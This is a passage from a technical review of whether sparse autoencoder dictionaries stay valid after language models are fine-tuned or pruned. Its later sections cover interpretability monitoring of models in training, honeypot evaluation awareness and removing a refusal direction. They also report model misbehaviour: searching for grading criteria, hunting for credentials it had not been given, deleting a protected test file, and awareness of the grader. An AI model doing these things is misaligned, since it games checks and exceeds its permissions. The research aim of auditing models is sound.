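The 2024 team also found a repair for the large activations that needed little training. They took the base dictionary for Mistral and trained it further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile. Training the chat model's own dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, or 160 times as many. The reduction in training steps was smaller, about tenfold, because they used batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096 to adapt the dictionary.

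They then tested both dictionaries on all tokens, including those they had previously filtered out. The adapted dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as the one trained from scratch and had a lower L0. This was their first attempt, and they did not tune the training settings, so a better procedure might need even less data.

The training and test text both came from the Pile, so the dictionary had adapted to the chat model but not to conversations. The result therefore does not show that 5 million tokens are enough to learn what chat training added. The team did not check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret as those trained from scratch.

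### How far fine-tuning has moved the model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project for an AI safety course, applied public base-model dictionaries to layer 8 of a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and layer 6 of a Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The students used about 256,000 tokens from each dictionary's training text and left out the largest activations when measuring FVU and loss.

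| Model | L0 | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90.2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | 53.6 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 84.7 | 11.27 | 4.21 |

On the mathematics model, the dictionary missed more of the variance than on the base model, but the loss rose only slightly more. On the Python model it failed, with an error eleven times that of always guessing the average activation. The Python model came from Gemma's chat version, on which dictionaries had already failed, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model. Its result therefore doesn't show that code is harder than mathematics for a dictionary to rebuild.

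Before applying the dictionaries, the students measured the average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations on the same token, which was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This check only requires running both models on the same text, and it correctly predicted which transfer would fail. But two pairs of models are too few to set a threshold. A high similarity can also be misleading, because a few large dimensions can dominate the cosine as they dominate the FVU.

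The students did not train dictionaries on the fine-tuned models, so they could not tell how much a new dictionary would have reduced Mistral's FVU of 0.42. They also tested on general text, although someone inspecting a mathematics model will mostly want to know what happens when it does mathematics.

### Testing on conversations

The 2024 team ran a small test of this kind on Mistral's chat version, using its answers to about 50 instructions. Both dictionaries reconstructed these conversations less accurately than text from the Pile, but the base dictionary did about as well as the chat one. In this test, the loss of accuracy came mainly from the text the dictionaries were trained on, not from the change of model.

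Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they trained new dictionaries on that model at layers 9, 20 and 31, using ordinary documents wrapped in Gemma's chat format. They then generated 1,024 answers to prompts from Google's fine-tuning data. Splicing in the base dictionaries raised the loss on these answers only slightly more than splicing in the new ones did, but the gap in FVU was larger.

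Their re-weighting hypothesis comes from this difference, because a dictionary that misses chat features that have little effect on the next token would have a higher FVU but almost the same loss. The loss would then be a poor guide for an auditor looking for such a feature, such as one representing the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

The loss is even less informative on user prompts, where Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in the base dictionary sometimes lowered it. They explain that fine-tuning teaches a chat model to write good answers, not to predict what users will type. A dictionary that removes some of the effects of chat training could therefore improve the model's predictions of user text.

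The simplest correction is to rescale the instruction-tuned model's activations to the average size of the base model's. This lowered the L0 but gave a very slightly worse trade-off between L0 and FVU, so the two versions of Gemma 2 9B differ in more than overall scale.

Transfer also worked for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, although it had failed for the first-generation Gemma of similar size. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) spliced a base dictionary into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured the loss over 409,000 tokens of web text. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Moving the dictionary to the chat model added only 0.023 to the rise, but the dictionary described both models poorly, since a rise of almost 0.9 is nearly six times what the students measured for Mistral's base model.

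### Deeper layers

None of the tests so far covered the last layers of the model. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Wang and colleagues then spliced both sets of dictionaries into the instruction-tuned model and varied the number of active features.

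From layer 1 to layer 23, the base dictionaries did almost exactly as well as the new ones. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the new one did. The gap was much larger when the model was responding to instructions, although these responses were only 30 tokens long. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's last layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs to follow instructions.

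This is plausible because small changes in the outputs of successive layers can add up in the residual stream. The last layer also feeds directly into the choice of tokens, which fine-tuning changes most directly. Still, this is a single model of an unusual kind, and the results for its early layers are hard to interpret. Splicing a dictionary into an early layer of the base model sometimes lowered the loss, so a small change in loss there does not necessarily mean that the reconstruction was accurate.

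Their measure of explained variance also gives higher scores than the usual one, because it divides the error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance. A dictionary can therefore score well partly by reproducing any large constant part that all activations share.

### Pruned models

Developers also make models smaller or faster without training them. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, another pruning method, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

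Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, they compared the original model's released dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned model. On the residual stream, the released dictionary had an FVU of 0.133 and the new one 0.117. The gap was wider for attention output (0.198 versus 0.141) and feed-forward output (0.369 versus 0.250).

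The ranking reversed for loss on the residual stream, which rose by 0.11 with the frozen dictionary and 0.17 with the new one. A better-trained new dictionary might have done better on both measures, so this is weak evidence that retraining is unnecessary. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the old dictionary by zeroing a quarter of its weights, which left the FVU on the residual stream unchanged.

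*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares both pruning methods at layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B. The table shows the results for a released dictionary and the pruned model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the next-token loss. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
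|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using the old dictionary after Wanda removes up to half of the weights. But a model with a perplexity of 34,020 can hardly predict text, and there is little reason to interpret it. After magnitude pruning, Gemma predicted worse than random guessing from its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Yet the FVU of 0.077 was lower than for 41 of the 44 released dictionaries that Delisle and Tan compared on undamaged models. In this case L0 was a clearer sign of the damage, since more than half of the usual activity had disappeared.

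The FVUs are probably so low because the average includes tokens with very large activations. When Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the same layer, they first rescaled every dimension to the same variance, which limits the influence of dimensions with large activations. With 64 active features, the FVU was 0.367 on the original model and 0.278 after Wanda pruned half of its weights, so the activations became easier to reconstruct as pruning degraded the model.

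The results for Gemma 2 2B are easier to believe. The released dictionary's FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.283 when Wanda removed 30% of the weights, and to 0.369 when magnitude pruning removed the same share. At 50%, FVU was 0.373 with Wanda and 0.533 with magnitude pruning. The number of changed weights therefore poorly predicts whether a dictionary will transfer. Wanda does less harm because it spares weights that receive strong inputs, so the activations change less.

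The two pruning studies also show that FVUs from different papers are hard to compare. Both used Wanda to remove half of Gemma 2 2B's weights and applied a released dictionary to the residual stream at layer 12. Gupte and colleagues' figures imply an FVU of 0.133, while Borobia and colleagues report 0.373. The choice of dictionary, text and tokens evidently affected FVU more than pruning did, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

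### What reconstruction leaves open about single features

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different features. Delisle and Tan trained five dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, only 6% of the 50 most important features in one dictionary had a close match in another. When they retrained the dictionaries with a penalty on feature strength, the figure rose to 95%. The FVU outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387, so it did not reflect the increase in matching features.

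Besides reconstruction, Gupte and colleagues tested whether someone can use the features to change one fact in the model, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. On the residual stream of the pruned Gemma, the new dictionary did better on all three attributes of cities and the frozen one did better on all three attributes of Nobel laureates, a split that neither FVU nor loss would have predicted.

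Borobia and colleagues tried to count the features that survive pruning by training new dictionaries on Gemma 3 1B before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if its writing direction and one in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. They infer that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialized ones.

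A simpler explanation may be that many features match only because they began in the same place, since Borobia and colleagues probably used the same random starting point for the dictionaries from before and after this pruning. Those dictionaries matched on 52% of their features, while dictionaries trained on the same model from different starting points matched on fewer than 4%. Rare features would match most often because training adjusts them least.

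Their test of causal effects has a similar weakness. Removing a surviving feature changed the original model's predictions by 0.695 on average, and removing a non-surviving one changed them by 0.696. Because they compared the result with the model's original output, both figures probably consist mostly of the dictionary's reconstruction error, which is present whichever feature is removed.

Individual features may still work even when the dictionary fails at reconstruction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, the students sampled 1,000 ordinary features from each dictionary and correlated their activity in the base and fine-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about 10% of Gemma's features still had a correlation above 0.8, even though its dictionary was useless for reconstruction. The students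 warn that these high correlations could be noise. They also did not read the passages on which these features fired, so it is unknown whether the old labels still described them.

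## Whether features keep their meaning after fine-tuning and safety training

Whether anyone can trust an old label on a fine-tuned model depends on why frozen dictionaries transfer at all. Researchers have offered three explanations:

| Explanation | Reconstruction on the new model | Feature activity on the same text | Old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations barely move | As good as before | Almost unchanged | Stay true |
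| Fine-tuning puts old features to new uses | Nearly as good | Changes, sometimes a lot | Stay true for some features and mislead for others |
| Fine-tuning adds new features | Worse wherever the new behaviour appears | Mostly unchanged | Stay true, but leave gaps |

All three can be partly right, for instance on different tokens or at different layers.

### Separating new text from a new model

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each model, they used three layers, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of general text.

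They then measured the FVU of these dictionaries in three conditions:

- the base model reading general text
- the base model reading conversations between people and chatbots
- the chat model reading the same kind of conversations

Switching from general text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3% (presumably percentage points). The change of text therefore raised the FVU about twice as much as the change of model, in line with the 2024 team's small test on Mistral. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make its base and chat versions more alike.

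For comparison, Galichin and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the chat models' activations on conversations. The frozen dictionaries did about 9% worse than these, even though the new ones had learned from only 0.5 billion tokens. Some of this gap may come from the training data rather than the change of model, because only the new dictionaries had learned from conversations. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on conversations would have separated the two causes, but they did not train one. The 2–3% figure is a better estimate of the loss caused by changing the model.

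### Which features fire on the same token

Similar activations in the base and chat models could explain the dictionary's small loss on most tokens, but not on all of them. Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of general text and paired their activations. They kept the pairs that clearly differed, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these pairs made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer.

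On the tokens that differed, they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio (ER) compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

ER = mean of ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² ÷ mean of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the frozen dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio (IR) compares the sets of active features:

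IR = number of features active in both versions ÷ number active in at least one

Across models and layers, the ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the IR from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each code has exactly 100 active features, the two versions share about 18 of them at an IR of 0.1 and about 67 at an IR of 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary can describe what changed in the chat model, but with different features, which they call feature drift.

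The ER is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a dictionary perfectly reconstructs everything the chat activation shares with the base activation, but misses half of the difference between them, measured in squared length. Its ER would be 0.5. The reported values of 0.3 to 0.7 are therefore compatible with a dictionary that misses 30% to 70% of what fine-tuning added.

A low IR could mean that the chat model uses other features, or that the dictionary describes these activations badly and picks features almost arbitrarily. Galichin and colleagues rule out the second explanation because FVU rises only slightly overall. But that figure is an average over all tokens in conversations, while the IR comes from a minority of tokens that they selected because the two versions disagreed. They also did not measure how far the IR falls when someone adds random noise of the same size to the base activation.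 Some of the 100 active features barely make the TopK cutoff, so almost any disturbance would replace them.

### Four short fine-tunes of one model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured feature drift during training. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each, and the last used only 50.

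Chopra paused every 400 examples to run the model on held-out text from its own task. At three layers, the activations went through frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with up to 262,144 features. The table shows how similar the model after training was to the model before it, first in its raw activations and then in its feature codes from the largest dictionaries:

| Training task | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 13 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
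|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The raw cosine never fell below 0.96, and stayed at 0.996 or higher at layer 7. The codes changed far more. For vectors of equal length, the squared difference is 8% of the squared length at a cosine of 0.96 and 89% at 0.557. Most of the change came early. At layer 22, the first 400 of the 2,000 examples caused 59% of the final drop for logical inference, 71% for mathematics and 81% for refusal.

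These numbers contradict the idea that stable activations imply stable features. The raw cosine can stay high simply because a few large dimensions dominate it. But the size of the drop does not show how much the features' meanings changed. A wide dictionary often splits one concept into several closely related features, and a small rotation of the activation can switch which of them is active. The feature cosine then drops sharply, although a person reading the labels would notice almost no change. Chopra saw the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, so fine splitting in the largest dictionary cannot fully explain the drop. As with the IR, a comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

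The choice of text probably also affects how much drift a test finds. The students who tested Mistral-7B found very little drift in its mathematics version, but they ran both models on general text, while Chopra used text from the task that the model had just learned. The students also used an earlier layer and a different measure, which could account for some of the difference. A check on general text can miss drift on the inputs where fine-tuning was meant to change the model's behavior.

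### Which features changed, and whether safety training is different

Chopra also looked for the features behind the drift. Chopra first subtracted the old activations from the new ones, token by token, then removed the average difference and found the main directions in the remainder. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. Correcting the early layer might therefore mean adjusting little more than one direction, while the late layer would need many adjusted.

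Next, Chopra moved 500 old activations a typical distance along each direction and counted how many features switched on or off. For the directions that switched unusually many features, Chopra looked up the labels of the ten features that switched most often, and a language model sorted them into seven categories. At layer 22, code was the largest category for both mathematics (25% of the features) and logical inference (40%), although neither task involves programming. Chopra infers that fine-tuning also disturbs features unrelated to its goal.

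These percentages are five features out of 20 and four out of 10. The labels are another possible explanation, since a feature labeled as code might also respond to the rigid layout of the training examples. Nobody checked the old labels on the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning changed a feature or its label was always too narrow.

Chopra has even weaker evidence for the conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly changes the early layers. For refusal, Chopra counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, compared with 1 for logical inference, 0.5 for mathematics and 0.2 for tool calling. But the procedure takes ten features for each unusual direction, so these counts only reflect the number of such directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The feature cosines don't show this early-layer pattern. For refusal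 they fell to 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, almost the same values as for mathematics.

Google had already instruction-tuned the starting model, which makes the result even harder to generalise. The experiment measures the effect of training a chat model on 2,000 more refusals, not how a base model first learns to refuse.

### Refusal as a test case

Refusal is a useful test because base models don't habitually refuse requests, and because chat models seem to represent refusal in a simple way. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls it. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If fine-tuning built refusal from features the base model already had, a combination of features from the base model's dictionary should reproduce this direction.

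Galichin and colleagues tried this at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the refusal direction from the chat model's activations at the last token before its answer, subtracting the average on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Then they ran the frozen base dictionary on both the chat and base models' activations for the same instructions. For each model, they ranked the features by how much more active they were on the harmful instructions. They took the top features from each ranking and looked for the weighted sum of their writing directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.

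| Number of features | Cosine with refusal direction, base ranking | Cosine with refusal direction, chat ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 features ranked in the top 64 in both the base model and the chat model. An auditor who had used the base model to choose 64 features for detecting harmful requests would have missed 59 of the 64 that respond most to them in the chat model.

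To see whether the assembled directions r affect behaviour, Galichin and colleagues removed them from the chat model's activations at every layer and token while it answered 100 harmful requests:

x ← x − r(rᵀx)

An automated classifier rated all of the model's answers safe when no direction was removed. Removing the direction built from 64 chat-ranked features reduced the safe share to about 10%, the same as removing the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from base-ranked features left about 70% of the answers safe. Adding the chat-ranked direction to the activations at layer 15 made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base-ranked direction made it refuse fewer than 5%.

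The classifier checks for harmful content, so it would count a garbled answer as safe. The fall to 10% therefore means that the model complied. It also means that 64 directions from a dictionary never trained on the chat model are enough to suppress its refusals.

The origin of refusal is less clear from this result. A cosine of 0.51 means the assembled direction accounts for only about 26% of the squared length of the true one. The other 74% could consist of many more old features with small weights, or of something the dictionary lacks. Using more features would not settle this, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can build almost any direction if it uses enough of them. The difference between a new combination and a new feature is a matter of degree, depending on how many old features the new behaviour needs.

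The comparison between the rankings has two further weaknesses. First, the chat-ranked direction was closer to the refusal direction, so it might have worked better regardless of which features it contained. Galichin and colleagues report that it controlled refusals from 32 features upwards, where its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.44, and that the base-ranked direction never came that close. A fair test would compare directions with the same cosine. Second, the chat model received each instruction in its chat template, while the base model received plain text followed by a line break. Some of the 59 features may respond to harmful requests only inside the template, in which case the prompt format rather than the training changed their responses.

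Galichin and colleagues do not describe what the 64 features respond to in ordinary text, which is the main gap for someone relying on labels. It would count as feature drift if most of them already had labels such as "crime" or "danger", even though the chat model would be using them in a natural way and the labels would still help. It would also count as feature drift if they had labels such as "end of sentence", which would now be misleading.

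### Old features that fire more

In the best-documented cases, a feature seems to keep its meaning and become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in many unrelated situations. According to Galichin and colleagues, Wang's team found that the harmful examples amplified "misaligned persona" features that already existed in the base model. A persona is a type of character the model can imitate, and a base model's training text will have included many unpleasant characters.

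Galichin and colleagues cite two similar results from 2025. Ward and colleagues found a direction in base models that causes backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. Training on reasoning amplifies this direction. Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning changes a model's personality, it does so along directions the model already had. Studies of behaviour are consistent with these results. Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a competitive assistant with only 1,000 examples, and Lin and colleagues (2023) got much of the same effect from examples in the prompt, without training.

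Amplification is much better for transfer than the kind of change seen in the refusal experiment. If a persona feature still means the same thing, a frozen dictionary should detect it in the new model, and its label stays accurate. Only the alarm threshold needs rechecking, because a level of activity that was rare in the base model might be common after fine-tuning. If the feature starts to fire on different inputs, changing the threshold won't make the label accurate again.

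However, these studies cannot show how common amplification is, because researchers who search among the base model's directions will only find changes that involve those directions. The same applies to every experiment with a frozen dictionary, including those of Galichin and Chopra.

### Evidence for new features

Dictionaries trained with the fine-tuned model's activations contain features that seem new. Researchers using crosscoders have found features for tool use and apologies that are specific to the fine-tuned model. Aranguri and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the differences between base and chat activations and isolated features responsible for particular changes, including refusal. But a dictionary trained on differences will assign a single feature to any frequent change, even if that change is a fixed combination of old features. Refusal therefore appears as a new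 feature in one study and as a combination of old ones in another, and both descriptions could be correct.

A dictionary trained on web text may also lack a feature the base model already had, because the relevant situations were too rare in that text. The feature can then look new after fine-tuning. In a second study from 2024, three members of the team behind the first transfer tests found that a base model's dictionary could approximate the refusal direction if it had been trained on chat-focused data. The 9% advantage of Galichin and colleagues' new dictionaries over the frozen ones could also come from a difference in training text.

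Chopra and Galichin both found large changes in feature activity, so on present evidence stable activations cannot be the whole explanation. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning recombines existing features or creates new ones. To find out, one could train two dictionaries on the same conversations, one on the base model's activations and one on the chat model's, and run both on the chat model. If the base dictionary did just as well, fine-tuning would have added little that this dictionary could not describe. If it failed mainly on the difference between the two models' activations for the same text, it would be missing something that fine-tuning added, and the size of that gap would limit what a frozen dictionary can achieve.

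### How Anthropic follows features through post-training

Anthropic has used sparse dictionaries to compare checkpoints of its models during post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint. They confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints, then applied it to an early post-training checkpoint and to the final model. On several sets of text, they looked for the features whose average activity changed most between the two.

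Some of the text came from honeypots, invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence. A feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other on two of the four honeypot sets. Features for machine-generated text and fictional content were also among the ten that rose most on at least one set. Anthropic interprets this as the model increasingly representing the scenarios as artificial. The researchers measured only the prompts on one honeypot set, so the increase there could not come from the model's remarks about being tested.

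Anthropic's controls make it unlikely that a general increase in activity produced this result. Features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but the changes were mostly in features for the format of a conversation. This is further evidence that drift depends heavily on the text.

The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, the final model never misbehaved, and it mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. They then suppressed 14 directions one at a time, including the features that had risen. Each suppression made such remarks less frequent, and some caused misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The same interventions had a stronger effect on the early checkpoint, so the directions affected behaviour at both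 stages of training.

Anthropic reports that, on the early checkpoint, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. It also notes that a direction might mix representations of tests and ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would affect both. The analysis found no rise in features for deception, but Anthropic warns that the experiments are "far from airtight" and could have missed such features.

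The check on the dictionary is the weakest step in the case for transfer. Stable reconstruction error and sparsity are averages over a dictionary in which some features are numbered above one million, so they give almost no evidence about whether the few features behind the conclusion kept their meaning. The labels came from the passages that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic does not report comparing these between the two checkpoints, which would have tested more directly whether "fake or suspicious content" meant the same thing in both.

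For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the comparison over several post-training checkpoints and found no similar rise in evaluation awareness. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on the honeypots, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. But the system card also reports results from an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On a blackmail scenario, the oracle's descriptions very often contained signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. The two results are compatible because comparing checkpoints only reveals changes, so a feature that is already very active at the first checkpoint will not stand out.

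### When a feature's effect changes, or the feature is missing

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began using features to monitor the model during training. The SAE came from a post-training checkpoint and read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and evaluation awareness, regularly sampled training transcripts, and flagged those on which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

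The researchers also tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during post-training, and largely failed. One reason was that the same feature often influenced behaviour differently at different stages of this training, so a rise in its activity did not show whether it had caused a change in behaviour. They also found no clear relation between how much a feature's activity shifted and how strongly it affected behaviour. The differences between stages are the most direct evidence so far that a feature's effect can change while its label stays the same, although Anthropic gives no figures for how many features were affected.

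Even within one checkpoint, a label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made it search less, because it never considered the idea and worked on the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. In other cases, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and strong amplification made it less common. If further training shifted the balance between these two roles, the feature could fire on the same tokens as before but have the opposite effect.

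Anthropic lists one more limit, which is that these analyses used various early versions of Mythos Preview and may not represent the final model.

Some concepts were missing from the dictionary. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify. Verbal descriptions of its activations, produced by a method similar to the activation oracle, repeatedly mentioned concern about how the work would be graded. SAE features for rule-breaking fired at the same moment, but the SAE had no feature for awareness of a grader. The researchers suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned one.

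The same gap appeared in a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, examines grader awareness in coding tasks during training. Natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into written descriptions, showed this awareness rising from checkpoint to checkpoint in the tasks where a model could most easily exploit its grader. These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers compared them with linear probes, which gave broadly similar results. The analysis used a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

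The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs, but could not. Anthropic suggests that the dictionaries lacked the right features, or that its method of interpreting features did not identify them, since awareness of a grader is a complex idea composed of simpler ones. Either way, someone who relied only on the dictionary would have missed a trend that grew throughout training. Transferring the dictionary more faithfully between checkpoints would not have helped, because it had no usable feature for this concept. Anthropic proposes choosing text that contains the concept when training the dictionary or when interpreting its features.

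## Fitting a linear map between two versions of a model

When a feature fires differently after fine-tuning, the model may represent something different about the text, or it may represent the same thing along a slightly different direction that the old detecting direction no longer matches. A frozen dictionary cannot distinguish these cases because it still uses the old model's coordinates. Direct standardization, which chemists use to correct spectra for a change of instrument, can also correct activations for a change of coordinates. Researchers already repair linear monitors this way, as in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), but a dictionary also needs a second map to convert its reconstruction back into the new model's coordinates.

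### Folding the maps into the dictionary

Paired activations take the place of the chemists' transfer samples. With one row per token, they form a matrix X for the old model and a matrix Y for the new one, and researchers fit an affine map in each direction:

x ≈ yP↓ + b↓

y ≈ xP↑ + b↑

The arrows come from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, who moved dictionaries from small models to larger ones, so "down" meant towards the small model. Between two checkpoints, it means from the new model to the old. Like the chemists, Chen and colleagues write vectors as rows, so matrices stand on the right. In this notation the old dictionary is

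f = σ(xW_e + b_e)

x̂ = fW_d + b_d

where W_e and W_d are the encoder and decoder matrices, transposed. To apply it to a new activation y, one replaces x with yP↓ + b↓ and multiplies out:

f = σ((yP↓ + b↓)W_e + b_e) = σ(y(P↓W_e) + (b↓W_e + b_e))

The upward map then carries the reconstruction back to the new model:

ŷ = (fW_d + b_d)P↑ + b↑ = f(W_dP↑) + (b_dP↑ + b↑)

Both results have the form of an ordinary SAE. The mapped dictionary is therefore a new SAE with the weights

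(P↓W_e, b↓W_e + b_e, W_dP↑, b_dP↑ + b↑)

and nobody has to run the maps separately. The function σ stays the same, including the value of K or the thresholds, and every feature keeps its number and its label. P↓ changes the detecting directions and P↑ the writing directions, while the offsets only shift the encoder and decoder biases.

The algebra works only if there is no nonlinear step between the map and the dictionary. Chen and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 dictionaries partly because those released by Gao and colleagues start by normalizing each activation separately, which is a nonlinear step.

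Two maps fitted independently, one in each direction, do not undo each other. If a coordinate has the same spread in both models and a correlation of 0.9 between them, least squares multiplies it by 0.9 each way, so a round trip shrinks it to 81% of its size. Under JumpReLU, some features that barely passed their thresholds would then stay off. Chen and colleagues fit both maps together and penalize round-trip error from either side as heavily as the error of the maps themselves.

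### Estimating the map

For a stream of n dimensions, ordinary least squares must estimate n² + n numbers, and each token supplies n equations. It therefore needs at least n + 1 tokens for a unique solution, and many more for a reliable one.

A map fitted on fewer pairs can still score well on an easy test. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries from only 128 texts. On new texts, the maps picked the right counterpart out of 32 candidates 70% to 97% of the time, against 3% by chance. But matching a text requires only a rough resemblance. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) used 40,000 pairs to fit maps between models from different families. Those maps picked the right text out of 4,096 about 99% of the time but explained only 35% to 44% of the variance, far too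 little for a dictionary to work with.

The penalty in ridge regression pulls the map towards zero. Between two checkpoints it makes more sense to pull it towards the identity matrix I, since the new model started from the old one's coordinates. With centred activations, the solution is

P↓ = I + (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹Yᵀ(X − Y)

A very large λ gives back the frozen dictionary, apart from a correction for the average shift, and a λ of zero gives ordinary least squares. Directions that rarely vary in the data stay where they were, because the pairs contain little information about them.

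A stricter option, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces its use in language processing to maps between the word vectors of two languages. Mikolov and colleagues fitted such maps from a small bilingual dictionary in 2013, and Xing and colleagues added the orthogonality constraint in 2015. The method needs equal dimensions, known pairs and a linear relation. Two checkpoints of one model automatically meet the first two conditions, but the relation between them may not be linear.

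*Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the standard solution, which Schönemann published in 1966. One centres both sets of activations and computes the singular value decomposition

YᵀX = USVᵀ

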